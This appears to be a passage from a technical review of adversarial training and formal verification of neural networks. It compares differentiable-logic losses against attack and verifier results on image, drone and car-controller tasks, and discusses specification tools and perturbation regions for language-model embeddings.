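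Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 50.49% of PGD training with weight averaging, and used about half the computation. Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. On one of these runs, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 triggered the reset one pass too late, and accuracy ended at 7.9%. The reset also does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

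There is still no agreed explanation for the collapse, and Teymourian and colleagues say it is not yet fully understood. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the loss of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. These accounts may describe different aspects of the same event.

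### Recent audits

Longer searches during training reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD training collapse at larger radii. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines TRADES, a popular multi-step method that trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. Among CIFAR-100 runs that differed only in random seed, some produced networks with far higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack, so auditing one network does not establish the robustness of another trained with the same settings.

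Ordinary training can block the gradient too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers that read marks on ballots, because the networks' probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the arithmetic rounded them to exactly those values. The logit ratio needs a third class, which these networks lack, but a modified version made the attack work again.

*Keep It Real* (2025) covers defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One lost its robustness when the attack used an approximate gradient, while those with the most realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy. But at a radius of 16/255, the attack sometimes worked better with the approximate gradient than with the true one, which suggests some gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an audit of defences that clean images with a diffusion model. The audit traced part of the problem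 to software that computed the gradients incorrectly.

Language models may reduce the work such audits take. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent the published code of real defences. It broke 13% of them, and 75% of a set of simplified exercises. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences. Language models have improved so much since these results from March 2025 that the figures are a poor guide to what an agent could break now.

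## Training experiments scored by samples, attacks and verifiers

An audit only looks for violations, so it can lower a robustness figure but cannot confirm one. A verifier can do both on a small network. Several experiments therefore train the same small network with different losses and score each result with random samples, an attack and, in most cases, a verifier.

### One random point, one attacked point, every point

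In their 2025 framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the property that no output may move by more than δ = 0.05 when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by up to ε = 0.3. The experiment used samples and an attack but no verifier.

| Training | Pass, attack | Pass, random samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49% | 85.64% | 99.30% |
| DL2 | 92.38% | 98.08% | 96.96% |
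| Fuzzy logic | 92.18% | 99.15% | 86.27% |

The sample score uses one new random point per test image, so it estimates the average share of a ball in which the property holds. In the standard network, violations fill about 14% of the average ball. The attack needs to find only one violation per image, and it did so for 99.5% of the images. A verifier is stricter because it must also rule out violations that an attack would miss. Because the attack can miss violations, the 92.38% for DL2 is only an upper limit on the share of images for which the property holds.

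DL2 lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and fuzzy logic lowered it by 13.0. Some drop is unsurprising, since even a constant output satisfies this property. For each method, Flinkow and colleagues reported results from whichever of the last ten passes through the data gave the highest product of the three test scores, so the figures are slightly optimistic.

The attack scores are weak evidence that the gradient search worked, because the attack's 30 random starts could have found violations for most of the same images on their own. On the standard network, the starts alone would leave at least 0.856^30, or about 1%, of the images without a violation, and the full attack left 0.49%. On the DL2 network, 1.9% of random points violated the property, and the attack found violations for 7.6% of the images. If those images account for all the violations, an average of a quarter of their balls' volume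 is in violation, and 30 random points would usually hit a region that large.

A good score on this property also doesn't carry over to the class property, as Casadio and colleagues' clothing classifier showed.

### Adding a verifier

Flinkow and colleagues added a verifier in their 2026 comparison of logics. They used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images, and 340 colour photographs of dice, of which 68 were for testing. Each network had two small convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, and two fully connected layers. They trained each network for 100 passes through the data and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They used AutoPGD for the search, with 20 steps from two starts for the digits and clothing, and 30 steps from three starts for the dice.

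The verifier, Marabou, checked a fixed random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per question. Verification took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training.

Two attacks tested each network. One maximised the network's own training loss, and the other maximised the Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) loss, regardless of which loss the network had trained on. The table gives the results for the class property on MNIST at ε = 0.2. STL is the logic with Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator, and QLL has hardness p = 5.

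| Training | Accuracy | Random samples | Attack, own loss | Attack, QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 94.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6% | 94.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Product | 97.6% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Yager | 97.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
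| DL2 | 97.1% | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 97.7% | 85.0% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 95.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The logics rank differently depending on the score. QLL has the lowest pass rate when each attack uses the network's own loss, but the highest verified rate. Gödel logic scores 11 points higher than DL2 on random samples, but the verifier did not prove the property for any of its images.

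Because some cases are undecided, the true figure is known only as a range. For QLL, it lies roughly between the 46.0% that the verifier proved and the 67.8% that survived the attack. For DL2, the range is 10.4% to 23.1%. At half the training radius, the verifier proved 88.2% for QLL and left only 0.8% undecided.

Results also varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation of the verified rate was 23.2 points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2. DL2 averaged 10.4% over five runs, so to produce that spread, one run must have reached about 46% or more while the other four were close to zero. DL2 can therefore occasionally train a network about as well as QLL's average, but it usually fails.

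On Fashion-MNIST, the verified rate for the class property was 23.2% for QLL and 0.0% for DL2 and STL.

### How much of the gap comes from the attack

For Gödel logic, 94.7% of images passed the own-loss attack and none passed the verifier. Most of this gap comes from the loss that the attack maximised. If the search never moved from its two random starts, the pass rate would lie between 90.8% (0.953²) and 95.3%, because 95.3% of random points satisfy the property. The lower figure applies if violations fill the same share of every ball, and the upper figure if they fill a few balls completely. The observed 94.7% lies in this range, and the pass rates for the other three fuzzy logics lie in their corresponding ranges. Fuzzy losses are flat wherever the property holds, so a search that maximises them should hardly move.

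Switching the attack to QLL's loss closes 94.4 points of the 94.7-point gap for Gödel logic and 94.0 of 94.3 for product logic. For DL2 it closes 47.3 of 60.0 points, and undecided cases, at 26.4%, could account for the remaining 12.7. They could also account for what remains with the other logics, except STL. With STL, 8.2% of images survived the QLL attack, but the verifier proved none and left only 4.0% undecided, so the attack seems to have missed violations on about 4% of images. The large gaps show how badly an attack can fail when it uses a flat loss, but they don't measure how much a competent attack would miss.

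The flat loss also undermined training, which relied on the same kind of search. When the search stays at its random starting points, the network trains on random points. Fuzzy training raised the pass rate on random samples from 94.0% to about 95% but left almost every image open to attack, much as training on noise does.

An earlier experiment has a similar gap between attack and verifier results. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (2025), Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained MNIST networks to keep the output for the correct class above a threshold at ε = 0.4. Both the DL2 and the fuzzy-logic network passed the attack on 100% of images, but at the same ε, Marabou proved the property for 73 of 356 images (20.5%) with DL2 and 27 of 293 (9.2%) with fuzzy logic.

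The denominators apparently exclude timeouts, since they are smaller than the sample of 500 images. If so, the verifier proved the property for 14.6% and 5.4% of all 500 images. It found counterexamples for 57% and 53%, although the attack had found none. This attack also maximised the property's own loss.

The first DL2 experiments used no verifier. Fischer and colleagues required the probability of class y to stay above 0.52 throughout a ball of radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 99.95% of test images passed the attack, while accuracy was 92.18%. The ball includes the unmodified image, so if y is the true label, as the paper's notation suggests, every misclassified image violates the property and at most 92.18% of images could pass a perfect attack. Either the attack missed these violations or y was the network's own prediction. Testing the unmodified images as well would have shown which, with almost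 no extra computation.

### Clothing, dice and a single threshold

The 2026 comparison covers four more properties:

- Clothing and footwear: on Fashion-MNIST, the correct class must outscore every class in the opposite group, so a shirt may pass for a coat but not for a sandal.
- Not both: the network must never predict two opposite faces of a die together.
- Exactly one: the network must predict one face from each opposite pair.
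- Threshold: the score of the correct class must stay above a fixed number, 0.7 for MNIST.

The radius was 0.1 for clothing and the MNIST threshold, and 4/255 for the dice. STL and QLL have hardness 5 in the table.

| Property | Training | Attack, own loss | Attack, QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | Standard | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| | DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
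| | STL | 99.8% | 56.2% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| | QLL | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Not both | Standard | – | 56.5% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| | DL2 | 95.9% | 65.0% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| | STL | 97.1% | 97.4% | 73.5% | 0.9% |
| | QLL | 95.6% | 95.3% | 69.7% | 2.4% |
| Exactly one | Standard | – | 25.6% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| | DL2 | 90.0% | 34.1% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| | STL | 41.8% | 44.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| | QLL | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
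| Threshold | Standard | – | 19.3% | 2.0% | 14.2% |
| | DL2 | 100.0% | 62.7% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| | STL and QLL | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% |

QLL's advantage is clear for clothing, though its accuracy is about two points lower. Its advantage is not clear on the dice. STL is slightly ahead on "not both", although Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL consistently does better than any other logic. On "exactly one", QLL's 14.7% has a standard deviation of 10.3 points, so its lead over STL and even over standard training could be chance.

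The dice experiments also show that an attack can miss violations even when the loss is not flat. QLL's loss has a gradient everywhere, but for the QLL network on "not both", the QLL attack found violations for 4.7% of images. The verifier proved the property for 69.7% and left 2.4% undecided, so it refuted the other 27.9%. On "exactly one", the attack found violations for 50.3% and the verifier refuted 79.4%. To violate "not both", the search has to raise the scores of two opposite faces in the same image, which may be harder than raising one.

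An earlier dice experiment gave a much better result at a larger radius, 16/255. *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025) tested a smoothed loss on the "not both" property. The verifier proved the property for all 66 images it decided when the network was trained with this loss, and for none when it was trained with DL2, Gödel logic, product logic or standard training. Accuracy was 91.3%, the same as with standard training. The test set had only 69 images, and the poster gives no spread across seeds.

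A network can satisfy the threshold property without becoming more robust. Adding the same constant to all ten scores raises the score of the correct class but changes no probability, so accuracy and cross-entropy stay the same. An unclipped loss keeps falling with such a shift even after the property holds, while DL2's clipped loss stops falling once the search finds no violation. The 93.4% may therefore reflect higher scores overall rather than more resistance to perturbation. Flinkow and colleagues note that this property doesn't prevent the predicted class from changing.

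### Testing the explanations

Flinkow and colleagues discuss three possible reasons for the differences between logics: shadow-lifting, the range of the loss, and convergence to the exact min and max.

They conclude that their results support shadow-lifting, because the fuzzy logics did worse than DL2, STL and QLL. But on the MNIST class property, the verified rate was 0.0% for product logic and STL, which have shadow-lifting, and also for Gödel logic, which does not. On "exactly one", the verified rate was 3.4% for product logic and 2.9% for Gödel logic, both below the 6.2% of standard training.

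An earlier comparison on German traffic signs supports the same conclusion, though it did not use a verifier. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan required the total probability of each group of related signs, such as speed limits, to be very high or very low.

| Training | Constraint satisfied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 99.39% | 34.76% |
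| Yager | 90.06% | 33.44% |
| DL2 | 84.12% | 31.92% |
| Product | 79.76% | 28.00% |
| Łukasiewicz | 74.54% | 34.13% |
| Standard | 22.15% | 56.73% |

Gödel logic did best, although its gradient passes through only one condition at a time. All the logics reduced accuracy by more than 20 points.

Logical consistency did not predict success either. Flinkow and colleagues measured it by averaging the truth value of statements that should always be true, such as "P or not P", over all truth values of their parts. Łukasiewicz logic scored 0.93, product logic 0.78 and Gödel logic 0.60. The three ranked in the reverse order on the traffic signs, but with only three logics and one task, this may be a coincidence.

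QLL approximates the exact max more closely as p increases, but the results give no evidence that a closer approximation trains better. On clothing and footwear, the verified rate was 97.4% at p = 1, 90.4% at p = 2, 87.2% at p = 5 and 88.0% at p = 10. On "not both", p = 1 and p = 2 also beat p = 5 and p = 10. These differences are within the variation between seeds.

The size of the gradient is also unlikely to be the cause. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that the weight of the logical loss is hard to tune and strongly affects the results. In the 2026 experiments, training rescales the logical loss so that its gradient is always half as large as the data loss's gradient. A logic with tiny gradients so has as much influence as one with large gradients, unless its gradient is exactly zero.

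In the dice experiments, the networks trained on "not both" with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic match the standard networks to the last printed digit in accuracy and in every verifier score. Training seems to be reproducible, since STL and QLL, which have the same loss on the threshold property, also have identical results there. Unless the table contains a copying error, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz losses therefore probably never changed the weights, perhaps because their gradients were exactly zero. As the paper defines it, the Gödel negation of a truth value t is 1 if t is 0, and 0 otherwise, so it has no gradient. This explains the Gödel result, but Łukasiewicz negation, 1 − t, does have a gradient, so its result needs another explanation.

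The remaining differences are in the range of the loss and its flat regions. DL2's loss ranges from 0 upwards and is flat at 0, while QLL's can take any value and is never flat. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that both differences matter, but acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of the range from the effect of approximating min and max.

QLL's own formula for the class property favours flatness as the explanation. It compares the correct class y with all ten classes, including y itself. With z_i as the score of class i, the loss is

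(1/p) log( Σ_i e^(p(z_i − z_y)) )

The comparison of y with itself adds e^0 = 1 to the sum, so the loss is always positive, even when the property holds. Its range is almost the same as DL2's, yet training with it worked far better on average. The smoothed loss that did so well on the dice at 16/255 also compares scores with a function that is always positive and never flat, but its "and" and "or" also differ from DL2's.

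At p = 1 the formula is exactly the cross-entropy loss, and at p = 5 it is one fifth of the cross-entropy of a network whose scores are all five times as large. On the class property, QLL training is therefore ordinary adversarial training at a different scale, with an extra data loss on the unmodified images. The 46.0% result is good evidence that adversarial training beats training on a loss that blocks its own search, but much weaker evidence that a new logic helps.

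### Missing controls

The 2026 comparison uses standard training without attacks as its baseline. It does not include a network trained by PGD on ordinary cross-entropy, so its results cannot separate the benefit of training on attacked points from the benefit of the logic. The formula above suggests that the logic adds little for the class property, but how much it adds for the clothing and dice properties remains an open question.

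Each logic also determined both the search and the weight update. A fairer test would use the same search on unclipped scores to find the bad points for every logic, and vary only the loss at those points. If DL2 and Gödel logic then matched QLL, the search would explain their worse results. Adding a clipped version of QLL and an unclipped version of DL2 would similarly test the effect of the weight update.

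None of these experiments deliberately trains on random samples alone, or combines many samples with a mean, a max or log-sum-exp. The results for the fuzzy networks whose search hardly moved suggest that training on random points would do little to raise the verified rate, but the experiments weren't designed to test this. The 2025 poster lists training on sets of samples as a next step.

Certified training is the most important omission, because it directly targets what the verifier measures. In Jovanović and colleagues' comparison, interval training certified nearly twice the share of MNIST images that the verifier proved for QLL, and more than twice the share of Fashion-MNIST images, even though the radius was 0.3 instead of 0.2. The networks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make certified training the natural baseline. In 2024, Flinkow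 and colleagues had already named it as the immediate focus of their future work.

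## Applied cases: controllers and language models

The image networks in these experiments have hundreds of inputs, and their regions are balls around individual images. A controller may have only two to six inputs, each a physical quantity with known limits, so engineers can state a property over one large box of input values. Useful regions are harder to define for text, because a ball around a sentence's vector may not contain the vector of any other sentence.

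### An aircraft property with an "or"

ACAS Xu is an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and a standard test case for verifiers. According to the tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing network properties, it consists of 45 networks with five inputs each: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

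Property 2 concerns a distant and much slower intruder. Its region is a box with three limits:

- distance at least 55,947.691 feet,
- own speed at least 1,145 feet per second,
- intruder's speed at most 60 feet per second.

The angles can take any value. Within this box, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which would make it the worst advisory. So at least one other advisory must score higher:

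y_COC < y_WL or y_COC < y_WR or y_COC < y_SL or y_COC < y_SR

With the exact minimum for "or", the violation score is y_COC minus the highest of the other four scores. (A tie counts as a violation here, because the comparisons are strict.)

Different advisories may outscore "clear of conflict" at different intruder positions. As with any "or", bounding each of the four comparisons separately from above would therefore test a stronger property, that a single advisory outscores "clear of conflict" everywhere in the region. A verifier avoids this problem by searching for a counterexample, a single point where "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as all four others. These linear conditions must all hold at once, so one query is enough. The class property for ten classes needs nine queries, one for each comparison that could fail.

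The choice of "or" matters more in training. Suppose "clear of conflict" leads every other advisory by 0.2. The exact minimum of the four violations is 0.2, with a full gradient for one comparison. DL2 multiplies the violations, which gives 0.0016 and a derivative of only 0.008 with respect to each. The soft "or" of Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) at hardness 5 gives 0.2 − (log 4)/5, or about −0.08, so it treats the violated property as satisfied.

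Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 framework paper shows how to translate property 2 into a box and a loss, but the printed box has 60 feet per second as the lower limit on the intruder's speed, when it should be the upper limit. Training on that box would cover fast intruders and leave out slow ones. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, because the team trained a drone controller instead, as the ACAS Xu training data are not public.

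### The gliding drone

The drone imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its network reads two velocities, the pitch angle, the rate of pitching, and the horizontal and vertical positions x and y. The output, the position of the centre of mass, ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. The drone should glide along the line y = −x. Flinkow and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units for each of four properties:

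1. Far above the line, the output is at least 0.187, which pitches the drone down.
2. Close to the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. Just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187, which pitches the drone up.
4. Close to the line, the output is smooth: ‖f(x₀) − f(x)‖ ≤ 0.3‖x₀ − x‖, where x₀ is a data point.

The search took 50 steps from each of 80 random starts. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the training data as a share of the output range.

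| Property | Training | Error | Pass, random samples | Pass, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far above | Standard | 3.0% | 96.88% | 34.38% |
| | DL2 | 5.5% | 100% | 98.44% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 5.7% | 100% | 98.44% |
| 2. Close | Standard | 3.0% | 23.44% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 8.6% | 100% | 95.31% |
| | Gödel | 9.0% | 100% | 82.81% |
| 3. Fast dive | Standard | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 10.2% | 100% | 95.31% |
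| | Fuzzy logic | 9.7% | 100% | 92.19% |
| 4. Smooth | Standard | 3.0% | 57.81% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 15.4% | 100% | 71.88% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 18.0% | 100% | 93.75% |

Training on the properties clearly helped, but the error at least doubled in three of the four cases. A constant output of 0.187 would satisfy all four properties, so only the data loss trains the controller to steer in response to its input.

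Every percentage in the last two columns is a multiple of 1/64, so the scores apparently come from 64 test points. For smoothness after DL2 training, one random sample per point found no violations, but the attack found violations for 18 points. The random samples may have missed them because the violations are confined to a small region around x₀, where the smoothness limit is tightest. If they lie within a tenth of the box's width of x₀ in all six coordinates, they fill at most 0.2⁶, or 0.0064%, of the box, and finding them takes a gradient. Alternatively, violations might fill 5% of each of the 18 boxes. There would then be a 40% chance that all 18 single samples missed, while the 80 random starts would find nearly every case without a gradient.

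The study used no verifier, so the attack pass rates are upper limits on how often the property holds. The controller has six inputs and 96 hidden units, making it much smaller than the image networks the same group later verified.

On property 2, the networks trained with Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product-based logic each passed the attack on 82.81% of points, with almost the same error. The results match because an output cannot be both below 0.184 and above 0.19, so at least one of the property's two conditions always holds. If that condition has truth 1 and the other has truth t, all three versions of "and" return t. Yager's formula also returns t, but its network scored 85.94%, so the difference must come from the implementation or from chance.

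### When the conditions don't fit a box

The drone is far above the line when x + y ≥ 2. This condition links two inputs, so its region has a sloping edge that a box with fixed limits on each input cannot describe. Flinkow and colleagues therefore replace x in the condition with the data point's horizontal position. For a data point at x = 10, the condition becomes y ≥ −8. If x can still vary over its whole range, as the printed definitions allow, the box includes the state x = 0.48, y = −8. There the drone is more than 7 metres below the line, yet the property requires it to pitch down.

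A change of variable would remove this problem. If h = x + y replaces y as a coordinate, "far above" becomes h ≥ 2. The original limits on y become limits on h − x, but the region is still convex, so a search can project onto it. Verifiers such as Marabou accept linear conditions on several variables, so they can check the sloping region directly.

A region can also be empty by mistake. The printed condition for "moving fast" requires a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the listed velocity range is 0.97 to 3.49. No state meets both, so property 3 as printed is true of every network, and a verifier would prove it immediately. But the standard network failed it on every random sample, so the code must have used a different condition or different units.

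### From one decision to a whole journey

A proof about a box of inputs covers one decision of the network, but a controller's decisions determine which inputs it receives next. In slides for a Dagstuhl talk, Flinkow (2026) cites a finding by Bak and colleagues that ACAS Xu networks verified as safe in isolation were unsafe in a closed loop, where the aircraft follows the advisories and the network keeps receiving new readings.

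Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, gives a small example in which a property of the network does guarantee safety over the whole journey. A car must stay within 3 units of the middle of a road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network c receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The property is

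for all |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25: |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The limit of 3.25 is the edge of the road plus the sensor error. The limit of 1.25 follows from the car's motion. At each step the position changes by the velocity plus the wind, so

next position = c(x, y) + 2 · position − previous position + change in wind

Replacing the two positions with their sensor readings introduces an error of at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the middle. If the car is on the road at two successive steps, it is also on the road at the next one, and so at every later step. Daggitt contrasts this kind of proof with automated reachability analysis, which follows the system for a fixed number of steps and quickly becomes slower as that number grows.

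### Training on stored counterexamples

Counterexample-guided training alternates between a learner and a checker. The learner trains the network on a finite set of states. The checker, a verifier or a strong search, looks for a violating state anywhere in the region. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training set and continues training. The loop ends when a verifier proves the property.

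The car shows how this works. Suppose the controller is c = ax + by, with both weights initially 0. The greatest value of |c + 2x − y| in the box is

3.25 · (|a + 2| + |b − 1|)

which is 9.75, at x = 3.25 and y = −3.25. Following the gradient at this state until its value is zero gives a = −1.5 and b = 1.5. The checker then finds a second violation at x = y = 3.25, where the value is 3.25. Training on both states leads to a = −2 and b = 1, which makes the value zero everywhere, and the verifier proves the property. For this linear controller, the two stored states are enough to determine the greatest value in the box. A nonlinear network usually needs many more, because repairing one state may affect only its neighbourhood.

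Ordinary adversarial training also looks for bad points, but it discards each one after use. In the earlier example with score θ₁ + 2xθ₂, a step that repaired x = 1 created a violation at x = −1. Storing both points prevents this, because the larger of their two scores is the exact maximum. Training with stored points can still fail, because the network may be too small to satisfy the property or each repair may create a new violation.

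The usual stability property uses a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V decreases at every step, the system approaches the target. The violation score is V(next state) − V(current state), which must be negative at every state in the region except the target. The learner can train V together with the controller.

The proof is harder near the target, where the margin shrinks to zero. If V is x² and each step moves the state from x to 0.9x, the score is −0.19x². At x = 0.001 this is about −0.0000002, so even a slightly loose bound fails to prove that the score is negative. The proof therefore usually leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, which needs a separate argument. A state near the edge of the box may also leave the box on the next step, and nothing has been proved outside it, so the guarantee covers only starting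 states in a set {V ≤ c} that lies entirely inside the box, because V cannot rise above c on the way.

These proofs are feasible mainly because there are few inputs to split. Dividing each side of the box into eight gives 64 small boxes for the car's two inputs and 262,144 for the drone's six. An image has far too many inputs for such a grid. Verifiers split only where the bound is inconclusive, so they usually need far fewer boxes than a full grid.

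### One specification for training and proof

Mistakes like the reversed speed limit are more likely when people write the box and the property once for training and again for verification. With Vehicle, a user writes the property once, and the program compiles it into a training loss, queries for a verifier, and code for proof assistants.

The car's network shows what the compiler has to do. It takes inputs scaled by (x + 4)/8, so the limits −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The absolute value can exceed its limit in two directions, which requires two queries. With x₀ and x₁ for the scaled readings and y₀ for the output, the first query asks for a point with

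16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

Undoing the scaling turns this into c(x, y) + 2x − y ≤ −1.25, a violation on the low side. The second query looks for a violation on the high side. If neither query has a solution, the property holds. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the program combines the verifier's answers into a verdict on the original property and reconstructs any counterexample.

The theorem about the whole journey can then use the network property as a premise. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes exporting a network's type and specification to several proof assistants. Daggitt argues that proof assistants cannot do the whole job themselves, because just writing down a large network may crash them.

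*Vancomycert* (2026) applies the same tools to a drug-delivery network. Its specification takes certain facts about the patient as parameters, so it can be reused for different patients. It also states the properties in clinical units and includes the rescaling as part of the network. The exponentials in the property have irrational values, so the specification approximates them in the safe direction, which can depend on the case. For example, e^(−0.1) lies between 0.9048 and 0.9049. An upper bound on a · e^(−0.1) must use 0.9049 if a is positive and 0.9048 if a is negative.

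The training side of Vehicle is less settled. Its tutorial chapter *Property-Driven Training* shows how to add the compiled loss to an ordinary data loss in PyTorch or TensorFlow. By default, Vehicle looks for violating inputs with methods based on the one-step attack FGSM, but users can supply their own search. The tutorial has a sign error in its example for the property f(0) > 2, where positive scores mean false. It gives the loss as f(0) − 2 instead of 2 − f(0), so minimising it pushes f(0) down and makes the property false.

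In June 2026 Daggitt listed what quantifiers should mean in such losses as an open research question. Capucci and colleagues cite two 2026 papers as initial evidence for their planned soft quantifiers: the comparison of logics by Flinkow and colleagues, and *Specification is All You Need*, an invited conference paper by Komendantskaya, Casadio and colleagues. The comparison uses a gradient search for "for all", so it tests QLL's soft "and" and "or" but not a soft quantifier.

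### Regions for language models

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding. Text is discrete, so gradient ascent cannot move gradually from one word to another, but it can move the embeddings. Training against embedding perturbations therefore works as it does for images, with a search that shifts the vectors within a small ball. The search can instead shift the hidden activations, which are the vectors that one of the model's inner layers passes to the next.

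The weakness is that a ball around a sentence embedding may contain no other valid sentence, as Flinkow and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, whereas every point of a pixel cube between black and white is a valid image. A proof for the whole ball would then not cover any rewording of the sentence. A larger ball may include rewordings, but it may also include sentences with a different meaning. For example, the embeddings of "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" could be closer together than those of two sentences with the same meaning. Vehicle's tutorial describes the same danger for any training that gives all points in a ball the label of its centre. If the balls around two examples with different labels overlap, no network can classify every point as required.

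A box can fit the rewordings of a sentence more closely than a ball. Suppose a sentence vector has 30 coordinates, and rewording the sentence changes one of them by up to 0.3 and the others by at most 0.01. A max-norm ball that covers the rewordings needs radius 0.3 in every coordinate. A box with a separate limit for each coordinate also covers them, but its volume is smaller by a factor of 30^29, or about 10^43. Training on the box therefore constrains the network over a much smaller region of points that correspond to no sentence.

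The convex hull of the rewordings, the smallest convex region that contains them all, fits even better. A search can explore the hull without constructing it, which avoids the objection, cited by Flinkow and colleagues, that construction takes too much computation. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the known rewordings, so with ten rewordings a search can vary ten non-negative weights that add up to 1. A verifier can use the same weights as inputs, with the averaging as an extra linear layer. However, neither the box nor the hull is sure to include a rewording that nobody collected.

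Attacks that add text fall outside these regions because they change the prompt's length. A region that perturbs the embeddings of a 20-token prompt contains only sequences of 20 vectors, so however large it is, it cannot include a prompt with ten extra tokens. Training on such a region may still make the model more resistant to added text, but even a proof that the property holds throughout the region would not guarantee this. Only tests with attacks that were not used in training can show whether the resistance carries over.

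A region of hidden activations can cover prompts of different lengths if the model first condenses the text into one vector, as some classifiers do. If the later layers give the right answer for every vector within ε of the original, then any edit that moves the vector by at most ε leaves the answer right, whether it replaces words or adds them. Researchers can measure how far known attacks move the vector. If an attack moves it by more than ε, the property does not cover that attack, though the model may still resist it. In a model that generates text, the later layers usually take one vector per token, so the problem of different lengths remains.
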